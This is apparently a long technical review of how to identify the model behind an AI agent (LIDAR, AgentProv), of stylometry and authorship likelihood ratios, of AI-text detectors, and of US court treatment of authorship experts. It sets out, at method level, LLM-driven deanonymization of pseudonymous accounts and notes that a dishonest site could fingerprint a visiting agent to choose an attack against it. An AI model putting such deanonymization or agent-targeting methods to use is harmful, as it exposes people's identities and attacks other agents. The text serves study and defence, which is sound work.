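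The harness has less effect on whether the work succeeds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness can have a larger effect for particular models and other kinds of work. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, one Qwen model ranked first of four when a reviewer step checked its work (93.6% of cases correct) and last when it had to find the policy by searching (82.1%). A DeepSeek model's results hardly changed. Even where success rates are similar across harnesses, an auditor who compares working habits needs references from the harness the agent uses.

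### LIDAR's three pairs of tasks

Wang, Xie and colleagues built their method, LIDAR, on that principle. The auditor runs a coding harness on its own computer and connects it to the service under test. The auditor can therefore inspect and fix the harness and record every file change and test result itself, leaving only the model behind the service hidden.

The auditor gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions that request the same result but differ in one condition.

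| Pair | Task | Change in the second version | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The instructions also require running the tests | Whether and how the agent checks its edit |
| Recover | Run the tests, fix a bug, confirm that the tests pass | The first test run fails with a temporary error that is safe to retry | Whether the agent retries at once, looks for a cause or changes the code |
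| Resolve | Make a function convert usernames to lowercase, without editing the tests | One test requires the original capitals | Whether the agent follows the specification or the faulty test |

On the first version of the blank-text task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after its edit. MiniMax M3 looked up where else the project used the function, explained its steps along the way and ran the tests. An auditor who saw only the finished code would miss most of these differences.

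From here LIDAR proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor runs all six versions in fresh sessions. Together they make one fingerprint sample.
2. Software translates each harness's records into common terms, such as "inspected a file" or "ran a test that failed", and computes 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe behaviour in a particular version, for example whether the agent tested after its last edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations over the six sessions. The numbers leave out model names and response times.
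3. For each known model in each harness, the auditor has already collected 15 samples through an endpoint it trusts. These models are "registered".
4. LIDAR scores the new sample x against each registered model c:

score(x, c) = log [ (1/n) · Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2t) ]

Here n is the number of reference samples for model c, and dᵢ is the distance from x to the i-th of them. LIDAR measures distance relative to how much each feature normally varies between runs of one model, and allows for features that rise and fall together. The constant t, set to 4, controls how quickly a reference's influence fades with distance. If a single feature typically varies by 0.5 between runs, a reference 1 unit away has d² = (1/0.5)² = 4 and contributes e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, while one 3 units away has d² = 36 and contributes about 0.01. Before scoring, LIDAR moves every reference three-quarters of the way towards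 its model's average, which limits the influence of one odd run.

The registered model with the highest score is the best match, but it may still be a poor one. A second classifier accepts or rejects the match based on how close it is and how far it leads the other registered models. LIDAR's verdict supports the provider's claim if the accepted match is the advertised model, and contradicts the claim if it is a different registered model. If the classifier rejects the match, LIDAR returns "unknown".

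### Closed and open lists

Wang, Xie and colleagues first ran a closed-set test, in which the true model was always among the registered ones. With 24 models from eight families, LIDAR ranked the true model first 91.39% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 96.30% in mini-swe-agent and 98.89% in OpenHands. The researchers developed the method on OpenCode and OpenHands and applied it unchanged to mini-swe-agent, so the 96.30% depends least on tuning. Removing the most informative pair, the conflict between specification and test, lowered average accuracy on the two development harnesses from 95.1% to 88.2%.

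A provider can serve a model that the auditor has never registered, such as a new release or a private fine-tune. A closed-set classifier will still attribute it to a model on its list, so the researchers also ran an open-set test. They registered 16 of the 24 models, used four others to develop the accept-or-reject step, and kept the last four for the final test. Those four came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families, so LIDAR had to distinguish them from registered models in the same families.

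In OpenCode, LIDAR accepted and correctly named 75.8% of the samples from registered models, and wrongly accepted 15.0% of the samples from unregistered ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share it got right in each group:

(75.8% + 85.0%) / 2 = 80.4%

The other two harnesses gave 79.6% and 80.3%. (LLMmap, which had no unregistered examples to learn from, wrongly accepted at least 90% of the unregistered samples in every harness.)

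These rates make a single verdict fairly weak evidence. Suppose a provider either is honest or serves an unregistered relative of the advertised model. A supporting verdict multiplies the odds of honesty by at least 75.8 / 15.0, or about 5. Any other verdict multiplies the odds of substitution by roughly 3.5 to 4, because about a quarter of honest samples also fail to get support. If 10 of 1,000 services cheat, a verdict of "unknown" or a contradiction would raise the probability that a service is cheating from 1% to about 4%. The rates are averages over four unregistered models, and a close imitation of the advertised model may get a supporting verdict much more often.

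An auditor can make a supporting verdict more informative by accepting fewer matches. One alternative calibration lowered the rate of wrong acceptances to 2.5% and the rate of correct ones to 58.8%, averaged over the two development harnesses. A supporting verdict then multiplies the odds of honesty by about 23, but about four in ten honest samples fail to get one. Since each sample takes only six short sessions, an auditor could also run several, though the errors in those samples may well be related.

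### Testing the choice of tool

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a much simpler behavior, which tool a model picks when several would do the job. One prompt is to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2pm, using one of four tools with identical descriptions, named create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. The models still prefer one, apparently because of the tools they were trained on.

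AgentProv asks 20 such questions 50 times each and shuffles the order of the tools every time. A reply with no tool call, or with a malformed one, counts as a separate outcome. The test then compares the suspect endpoint with a trusted reference:

T = (1/K²) · Σₖ Σₐ [ R(a, k) − S(a, k) ]²

K is the number of questions, R(a, k) is the share of replies to question k in which the reference chose tool a, and S(a, k) is the same share for the suspect. The calculation is the same as Gao and colleagues' MMD for one-word answers, with tool names in place of words. The permutation test is also the same, except that it shuffles answers only within each question. The 1,000 requests cost well under a dollar.

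At a 5% significance level, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well. Zhu and colleagues' rank test also distinguished every pair but raised two false alarms. The methods' results differed when the researchers kept the weights fixed and added instructions that a provider might insert without telling the customer. Because the weights were unchanged, every rejection in this table is a false alarm.

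| Added instructions | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three system prompts, five models | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Safety policy, six models | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Agent instructions, six models | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

A system prompt containing only a space made Model Equality Testing reject three of five models. Tool choice is evidently steadier than wording, but the samples are small. One false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 30%. In the last row, which is the most relevant to agents, AgentProv wrongly rejected two of six models.

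The researchers also audited nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Five of the nine reported longer prompts than the researchers had sent, a sign of hidden instructions. Model Equality Testing rejected eight endpoints, the rank test seven and AgentProv two. Nobody outside the providers knows which models were running, so AgentProv may have avoided false alarms or missed real changes. Its results on quantized models suggest it misses some. It accepted the 4-bit version of one model and rejected that of another, whereas both text tests rejected both. A text test is therefore better for a customer who objects to undisclosed quantization, and AgentProv is probably better for one who mainly fears a different model.

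Neither kind of test is much use if the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. When a simulated provider sent half of its requests to GPT-4o and half to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv accepted the endpoint.

### What a shop can observe

LIDAR and AgentProv both require the auditor to give the model tasks, which O can do with its provider. A furniture supplier can't ask a purchasing agent to fix a bug in some code, but it can record what the agent does on its own website.

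Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon tasks. Average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 within one harness. F1 rose with the number of recorded events, from 0.27 after the first 10 to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. It fell as the list of candidates grew, from 0.96 with two models to 0.74 with 14 on one of the shopping tasks. Unregistered models were a problem here too. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognize when it was on the list, but when it was missing, on three of the four sets of tasks the classifier did worse than chance at detecting that the model was unlisted.

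Random delays or a prescribed browsing routine made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on similar sessions. A dishonest site could use such a classifier to choose an attack that works on the visiting model, so operators have a reason to hide the patterns that an honest shop would like to see.

### What a match establishes

A supporting verdict means that an agent behaved on certain tasks much as a registered model did when the auditor collected that model's references. Different weights can produce similar behaviour. Oderinwale found a divergence of 0.25 between Claude 3.7 and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller model trained on Claude's trajectories. That is about half the usual divergence between models. AgentProv also accepted both 8-bit copies it tested. Evidence about the weights themselves must come from another source, such as attestation, in which hardware signs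 a statement about the software running on it.

The verdict also applies only to a known harness. Wang, Xie and colleagues have not tested LIDAR on agents whose harness is hidden, or on agents that send different steps to different models. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies models from the arguments they give to tools and how they respond to error messages, and it also assumes a fixed harness. An operator auditing its own provider can meet that condition, but a supplier that has just received an order usually can't.

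Behaviour reveals even less about the operator and the principal. If two companies rent model M and run it in the same harness, their agents will have much the same habits, and an agent buying desks for Q will browse like one buying for P. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recognize seven browsing-agent products from their typing, scrolling and mouse movements, which comes a little closer to identifying the operator. A match suggests which company runs the agent if the product is that company's own service, but anybody could be running open-source software such as Browser Use. The match doesn't reveal who will pay for the desks in either case.

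## Identifying a person from writing style

An agent produces written messages as well as clicks and tool calls, and linguists have long tried to identify authors from their words. Stylometry does this by measuring features of writing style. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), the field relies on the assumptions that each person has a distinctive way of using language, called an idiolect, and that it stays stable enough across texts to allow comparison.

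A writer's style is usually distinctive for its combination of words, not for one unusual word. The Unabomber mailed bombs in the United States for years. Twelve expressions, including "clearly", "presumably" and "at any rate", connected his published manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Many people use each of these expressions, but hardly anyone uses all twelve.

### Attribution and verification

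Attribution means choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates, while verification means deciding whether one particular person wrote it, when anyone else might have. Koppel, a computer scientist, told a NATO meeting in 2007 that attribution is "not especially hard" with a few candidates and plenty of writing by each, but that this situation seldom occurs in real life. Deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote *Edward III* is an example of this textbook problem, but the police more often have a text and no suspects.

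An accuracy figure means little without the number of candidates. Mikros cites a method that picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Another method picked the right programmer out of hundreds about two-thirds of the time, using one sample of each programmer's code.

The furniture supplier has a verification problem. It has some old emails from P's buyer, Anna, and a new order that may or may not have come from her, but no list of the other people who could have sent it.

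### What the methods measure

The measurements mostly concern habits that writers hardly notice. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" hold sentences together and depend little on the topic, so a person uses them at similar rates in a complaint and in a thank-you note. They are hard to disguise because people don't choose them deliberately. Another measurement counts character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. For example, "desk" contains the 3-grams "des" and "esk". These counts capture spelling, word endings and punctuation at once.

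The useful features vary by language. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) count the particles that mark grammatical roles in Japanese. They also count which character follows each comma, because Japanese has no strict rules about where commas go. Mikros describes an experiment in which the same people wrote about the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution worked considerably better on the English texts.

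For a long time nobody knew which measurements of writing style worked best, because researchers tested them on different texts. Early studies often used literary works of disputed authorship, so they couldn't estimate how often a method was right (Stamatatos, 2009). Courts accepted one technique, CUSUM, as expert evidence although researchers considered it generally unreliable. *Quantitative authorship attribution* (2005), a master's thesis, was the first work to try most of the proposed measurements on a single dataset. The article that followed, *Quantitative authorship attribution* (2007), compared 39 types of measurement. Both recommend combining many measurements rather than relying on one.

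### A worked example: Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta, which dates from 2002, compares texts by their most frequent words. For each word, the analyst takes its rate in a text, subtracts the average rate in a group of writers, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the writers in the group differ. The result is a z-score:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

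Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

where n is the number of words. Suppose that either Anna or her colleague Ben wrote a disputed email. The table gives rates per 1,000 words for three function words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Group average | Standard deviation | Disputed email | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
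| the | 50 | 10 | 40 (−1.0) | 42 (−0.8) | 55 (+0.5) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 27 (−0.6) | 32 (+0.4) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 (+1.5) | 7 (+1.0) | 4 (−0.5) |

Anna's distance from the email is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.37, and Ben's is (1.5 + 1.4 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.63, so Delta selects Anna. Without dividing by the standard deviation, differences in "the" would far outweigh differences in "but", because "the" is much more common. A real analysis would compare the frequencies of a hundred or more words.

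Delta always picks the nearest candidate, so if a third colleague wrote the email, it would still select Anna. A closed-set classifier likewise assigns an unregistered model to one of the registered ones.

### Impostors, embeddings and grammar models

The impostors method deals with this problem by adding people who certainly didn't write the email:

1. Collect texts of the same kind by other writers, the "impostors".
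2. Pick a random subset of the features and a random few of the impostors.
3. Check whether Anna's known writing is closer to the disputed email than every chosen impostor's writing is.
4. Repeat many times. The score is the share of rounds that Anna wins.

If Anna wins only because one of her expressions also appears in the email, she will lose the rounds that leave it out. A high score therefore requires resemblance across many features.

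With neural embeddings, a network learns which features to use. As in LLMmap, the network converts each text into a list of numbers, but here its developers train it to produce similar lists for texts by the same person. The analyst then compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Embeddings can capture patterns nobody thought to count, but an analyst can't easily explain to a court which writing habits produced the score. Embeddings may also reflect topic as much as style.

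LambdaG, a recent method, removes the topic before it starts. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain how it works:

1. Replace words that carry content with labels for their part of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N".
2. Build a simple statistical model of Anna's grammar from her known texts. It estimates how probable each word or label is, given up to nine before it.
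3. Build 30 similar models from sentences sampled from other writers.
4. For each word or label in the disputed text, compare its probability under Anna's model with its probability under the others, and add up the results.

In symbols, with r reference models,

λ = Σₜ (1/r) · Σᵢ log [ P(t | Anna's model) / P(t | reference model i) ]

where t runs over the words and labels in the disputed text. A positive score means that Anna's model predicts the text better than the other writers' models do.

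### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The supplier needs a likelihood ratio to weigh an impostors score, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that Anna wrote the email. Ghatpande and colleagues describe this ratio as similarity divided by typicality. If the email resembles Anna's writing only in the ways that most business emails resemble one another, the ratio will be close to 1.

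Analysts convert scores into ratios by calibration. They collect pairs of texts of known authorship, some by one person and some by two, from a genre like that of the disputed text. They score every pair and use logistic regression to fit a line:

log₁₀ LR = α + β × score

Suppose the fit gives α = −3 and β = 5. A score of 0.9 then gives a base-10 log likelihood ratio of 1.5, which means the evidence is about 32 times more probable if Anna wrote the email than if somebody else did. A score of 0.5 gives −0.5, which means the evidence is about three times more probable if somebody else wrote it.

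Skipping calibration can exaggerate the evidence enormously. Barlow and colleagues read a score of 4 as a ratio of 10,000 to 1, and many of LambdaG's raw scores lay between 50 and 100. A score of 50 would mean a ratio of 10⁵⁰ to 1. They suspect that repetition inflates the scores, because LambdaG adds up every occurrence of a habit as if it were fresh evidence, although a writer who has used a phrase once is quite likely to use it again.

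LambdaG's raw score rises with each repetition of a writer's habit, so an impersonator could seem more genuine by overdoing it. Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife, Debbie, noticed that she used many semicolons and then used even more than she did.

To measure calibration and accuracy together, researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ · [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs ]

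Lower scores are better. A method that always returned a ratio of 1 would never change the odds and would score 1, so a score above 1 is worse than no evidence. A method that always gave a ratio of 4 in the right direction would score log₂(1.25), or about 0.32.

### Error rates, text length and genre

Ghatpande and colleagues tested authorship identification methods on 2,287 Japanese bloggers, using two posts of about 1,000 characters from each. Their best combination of counted features and embeddings had a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 0.325, about the same as a method that always gave a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the correct answer. Real ratios vary, and some favor the wrong answer. Combining systems made the correct ratios stronger and the misleading ones weaker.

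Barlow and colleagues ran LambdaG on fifteen collections of English texts. The table gives the calibrated results for six. The last column is calculated from the cost. It gives the constant ratio that would produce that cost if it favored the correct answer every time.

| Collection | Cllr | Equivalent constant ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.219 | 6.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 4.3 |
| Enron emails | 0.518 | 2.3 |
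| Yelp reviews | 0.713 | 1.6 |
| News articles | 0.808 | 1.3 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 1.2 |

Academic papers and news articles were the hardest, perhaps because editors and conventions smooth out individual habits. The Enron emails are the closest to the supplier's problem, but the disputed text averaged 876 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per author, much more than an order for desks would usually contain. If 50 people at P are equally likely to have written a message, a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of Anna raises the chance that she wrote it from 2% to about 4.5%.

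Results improve greatly with more text. In another email collection, with up to 9,500 tokens on each side, the cost sometimes fell below 0.005, which is close to perfect. But that test had only about 40 comparisons, and calibration on so few examples sometimes failed badly and pushed the cost above 1. For text messages with only about 100 tokens of known writing, the cost was above 0.9 however the researchers converted the scores, so the evidence was nearly worthless.

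Each collection contains a single kind of writing, so these tests compare emails with emails and reviews with reviews. They don't show whether an analyst could match Anna's emails to her text messages. The practice texts used for calibration should also resemble the case, but there is no agreed rule for how closely. Barlow and colleagues add that different ways of pairing the practice texts produce systematically different ratios.

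The analyst can introduce errors too. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), Grant describes a 2004 call from London's antiterrorism police. They had a suspect in custody and a document of about thirty pages, and would have to release him within forty hours unless they could prove he had written it. An analyst who hears this knows which answer the police want, and Grant now believes that the integrity of the analysis was compromised before it began. He therefore argues for validating the whole procedure an analyst follows in a case, not just the software. Ainsworth and Juola, in *Who Wrote This?* (2019), likewise consider validity tests and measured error rates the best guarantees of reliable authorship evidence.

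### Deanonymization with language models

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., February 2026) reported much better results than stylometry usually achieves at finding the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account. A language model summarized what each account's posts revealed about its owner, and a search found the accounts with the most similar summaries. A model then chose the best match, and a final step estimated confidence in that match so that the system could decline to answer when confidence was low.

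Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of findable people that it correctly finds.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on the forum Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
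| Match a Reddit user's comments across different film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

An older technique, which compares lists of attributes, identified at most 0.2% of people at 99% precision. Recall falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. On the Hacker News task, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

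Nearly all of this success probably comes from facts in the posts rather than writing style. Lermen and colleagues didn't measure how much style contributed, but they call the content of the posts their primary signal, and the design of their experiments supports this. For the comments a year apart, they told the model to list lasting traits such as city, profession and hobbies, and to skip traits such as sarcasm or wordiness. For the film forums, the summaries contained only films, ratings and dates, and recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

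Those figures assume that every person has a matching account somewhere in the pool. If only a fraction π do, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of people with an account in the pool whom the system matches to the wrong account, and FPIR is the share of people without one whom it matches anyway. If these rates are 45%, 0.5% and 1%, precision is 99% when everyone has an account in the pool and 31% when only one person in a hundred does. An attacker can compensate by accepting only high-confidence matches. A simpler version of the system still found about 9% of the people with accounts in the pool, at 90% precision, when only one person in 10,000 had one.

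Lermen and colleagues also warn that their subjects may be easier to find than most, since the Hacker News users had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. (The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test.)

A study that relied more heavily on style did much worse. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gave a language model measurements such as average sentence length, punctuation counts and vocabulary size for pairs of news articles, and asked it whether a given journalist had written an article. Half the articles were by that journalist. The model's F1 was 0.62 with five samples of the journalist's work and 0.65 with ten, against about 0.50 for a method that compared embeddings. When the system had to find candidates on the web, its list of 20 names included the true author 1.2% of the time. This rose to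 78.1% when it had a prepared database of journalists and their articles.

### When a model does the writing

All of these methods assume that a person chose the words. If P's buyer types "get us 12 standing desks, under 5k, by the 14th" and an agent turns that into a courteous email, the function words and punctuation come from the model. A little of the buyer's phrasing may survive, but the email will mostly reflect the model and the operator's instructions. Mikros notes that models tend to produce more standardized grammar than people do, without the small irregularities that help identify a human author.

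An impostor who has some of Anna's old emails can also give them to a model and ask for another in the same style. Studies that Mikros reviews found that such imitations are still detectable. GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author resembled one another but could be told apart from the author's genuine texts. Another study found that models struggled to reproduce the finer habits of ordinary writers from short prompts. But these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and in a Japanese comparison OpenAI's o1 was already closer to human writing than GPT-4o. A short business email also gives an analyst far less evidence than a literary pastiche.

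Often the words come from both a person and a model. PAN, a series of public competitions in text forensics, has run tasks since 2007 and offered one on this problem in 2025. As Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe it, 21 systems had to sort texts into six kinds:

- entirely human;
- human, then polished by a model;
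- begun by a person and continued by a model;
- by a model, then disguised to look human;
- by a model, then edited by a person;
- a mixture of human and machine passages.

The best system scored an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the best baseline. A test that can't reliably distinguish a buyer's own email from one a model has lightly edited won't show whether the buyer wrote a given email.

### Detectors of AI text and their errors

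Deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text is easier. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes this task as the successor to PAN's long series of authorship verification tasks. In 2025, the best of 24 detectors averaged 0.99 over several accuracy measures. To make the task harder, the 2026 edition instructed the models to mimic a specific human author.

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* reports that a simple baseline, a classifier that weighs word frequencies, wrongly flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts (5.2%) and missed 27 of 2,312 machine texts (1.2%). A flag therefore raises the odds that a model wrote the text about 19-fold, but most flags would still be wrong if machine-written texts were rare.

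Those rates come from essays, news and fiction like the texts in the training data. In 2025, ELOQUENT, a partner competition whose participants try to fool PAN's detectors, tested the detectors on 22 human texts from more varied sources. The detectors classified these as machine-written 15% of the time on average. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all of the errors to two texts, an excerpt from the 1992 Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. Two texts out of 22 could account for at most 9%, so either the 15% is a different kind of average or the explanation is incomplete. A treaty's formal, repetitive prose resembles a purchase contract more than most of the competition's texts do, so a supplier might see many false alarms on ordinary commercial documents.

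The share of texts that detectors failed to recognize varied even more, from about 8% in the easiest ELOQUENT collection to 62.5% in the hardest. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) found that detectors retrained on earlier attempts to fool them still missed some kinds of machine-written text.

Detectors make errors partly because they learn the writing patterns of particular models in particular kinds of text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes features that separated human and machine texts well in training but never occurred in a new domain. General measures, such as vocabulary patterns and how well a text compresses, kept working. Mikros also reports high false positive rates for people who write English as a second language. A supplier that rejected every flagged message would therefore turn away some customers who are not native speakers.

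A detector of machine-written text adds little information when a supplier receives an order from an agent, since the agent has already identified itself as software. A correct flag also doesn't distinguish P's authorized agent from an impostor's, because both would send machine-written text.

### What style can show about a principal

In the supplier's case, the principal is a firm, which has no idiolect. Stylometry could at best point to one employee, and a model writes most of the text that reaches the supplier. If the style of that text resembles P's earlier orders, the most likely explanation may be that P uses the same agent as before, or that somebody has copied the old orders. A change of style may mean only that O has switched to another model.

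The instructions that the buyer typed to the agent are in the buyer's own style, and O may have kept them. In the dispute six weeks later, when P says that it asked only for a quotation, an analyst could compare those instructions with emails that the buyer certainly wrote. A long history of instructions might provide useful evidence, but a single request of a dozen words would provide almost none. The analyst would also have to consider that people may write differently to software than to colleagues.

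When a model rewrites an order, the facts in it survive much better than the writing style. The delivery address, the project the desks are for and a reference to last year's purchase may identify P even if a model wrote every sentence. This is also a privacy problem, because a principal who wants to stay anonymous can't rely on an agent's neutral prose. Facts are weaker evidence for the supplier when they are easy to copy. For example, anyone with an old invoice can quote P's customer number. P's real delivery address is better evidence, because an impostor who gives it won't receive the desks.

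Even proof that Anna typed the instructions would not show whether she was authorized to commit P to $5,000, or whether P had withdrawn its approval the day before.

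## How courts have treated authorship experts

If the dispute over the desks reached a US court, a linguist might offer to compare the instructions O kept with emails that Anna certainly wrote. The judge would first decide whether the jury may hear the linguist. Judges have ruled on this kind of testimony since the 1970s. Those rulings all concern human writers, but they are the nearest precedent for a dispute over which model wrote something.

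### The tests for expert evidence

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal appeals ruling. Under Frye, a judge admits scientific evidence only if scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, lists Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states that still apply it.

The Supreme Court gave federal courts a broader test in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The judge acts as a gatekeeper and considers:

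1. whether anybody can test the method, and has done so;
2. whether other experts have reviewed it and journals have published it;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards control how experts use it;
5. whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

No factor is decisive, and some, such as error rate, make little sense for experts outside science, such as accountants. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's gatekeeping duty to every kind of expert but let judges choose which factors suit the expertise.

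Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert have applied those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment clarified that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Some judges had been leaving such questions to the jury. Under Rule 403, a judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value.

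### Clifford and Van Wyk

At the 1976 trial of Patricia Hearst, a kidnapped newspaper heiress, the defence called a psycholinguist who had compared her known writing with statements the prosecution attributed to her. The witness would have testified that Hearst could not have composed them. The judge excluded the testimony because the field was not generally accepted, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

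Six years later, prosecutors accused Russell Clifford, a former police chief in Pennsylvania, of mailing threats to his successor. The threats were in block letters, and prosecutors also had handwritten letters signed with Clifford's name. Both sets contained the misspellings "explodsives" and "figuar". The FBI reported a "strong likelihood" that Clifford had written the threats, but warned that it provided such results only to assist investigators, not for testimony.

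In *United States v. Clifford*, the prosecutors planned to show jurors the threatening letters and Clifford's own letters and let them compare the spelling without an expert. The judge nevertheless held a hearing on the linguistic method and excluded the handwritten letters, with or without an expert to explain them (Simmons, 1982). His main worry was how an analyst decides which similarities matter. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist who worked for the FBI, judged how rare a misspelling was by looking for it in a count of about a million words of American English, so "explodsives" counted heavily. But the envelopes of the threats had "Chestnut St" where Clifford's own sample had "Chesnu St", a difference the FBI report had not mentioned. Miron gave it little weight because a national word count would not include a local street name.

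Simmons also feared that the writer might have copied a text, taken dictation or imitated somebody else's style to incriminate them.

Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Clifford*, Hunter (1983) reversed the decision. The court reasoned that evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more probable, and that the shared misspellings clearly did. Jurors had long made such comparisons without help. In an earlier kidnapping case, they considered the spelling "approuch" in both a ransom note and the defendant's letter to a parole board. At Clifford's trial, the defence lawyer could warn jurors against reading too much into a coincidence.

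The reversal left open whether an expert could testify. Selznick writes that the trial court did not allow the linguist to testify, but the prosecutors never asked to call one.

In *United States v. Van Wyk*, Bassler (2000) ruled on the testimony of James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber case. Prosecutors had charged Roy Van Wyk with conspiring to send threats and offered Fitzgerald as an expert. Fitzgerald had read 22 letters, marked spelling, punctuation, threats and striking phrases in different colours, and charted which oddities occurred in both the known and the disputed writings. He had no degree in linguistics and used no statistics. Bassler accepted him as an expert based on his experience, then divided his testimony into three parts.

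- Fitzgerald could point out similarities between the letters and tell the jury how often he had seen a particular oddity before.
- He could not name Van Wyk as the author, or say that one person had written all the disputed letters.
- He could not rely on Van Wyk's history with the women who received them. Bassler objected that this amounted to calling Van Wyk the author because he was the aggressor, when the jury had to decide whether he was the aggressor because he was the author.

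Bassler found that text analysis had no known error rate, no recognized standard, no meaningful peer review and no system for accrediting experts. Nobody outside law enforcement had checked Fitzgerald's results. A conclusion from an FBI expert would also sound more objective than the method justified. Judges in several handwriting cases had already reached the same compromise, letting experts describe similarities between texts but not say who wrote them.

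One weakness of the compromise is that Fitzgerald could describe from memory how rare a shared habit was, even though the habit's value as evidence depends mostly on its rarity. He had no counts, so a defence lawyer had no figure to challenge.

### Experts who could name or rule out an author

Selznick finds six later cases in which a US court ruled on a linguist's testimony about authorship. The court allowed at least some of the testimony in all six, four of which were in state courts. Published opinions cover only a fraction of the cases in which linguists take part.

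| Case | Disputed question | What the court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011) | Did a murder defendant write an anonymous note blaming the victim's sister? | Comparisons by a stylistic linguist for the prosecution and a computational linguist for the defence |
| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (California, 2012) | Did the deceased write a letter that was critical to a will contest? | An opinion that the deceased did not write it |
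| *People v. Coleman* (Illinois, 2014) | Did the defendant write the disputed documents? | Similarities from one linguist and differences from another, with no opinion on the author |
| *In re Masters* (California, 2019) | Did a prisoner write incriminating documents used at his trial? | An opinion that he more likely than not did not write them |

The choice between Frye and Daubert doesn't explain these differences. Illinois applies Frye, yet its court in *Coleman* reached the same compromise as the federal court in *Van Wyk*.

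The two California courts let a linguist rule out an author, though other courts might not have let one identify an author. Ruling out an author may not be safer. People write differently to a lawyer than to a friend, so an expert who sees a change of style needs to know how often one person's writing varies that much, which is also an error rate.

The two remaining cases were federal, and both courts were more permissive. In *Dutcher v. Bold Films* (2019), a court in Utah put no limits on the linguist's testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2020) followed that decision in *Kleiman v. Wright*, a lawsuit against Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin. The plaintiffs claimed that the late Dave Kleiman had been Wright's partner. Wright denied writing some of the emails about the partnership and said an impostor had written parts of others.

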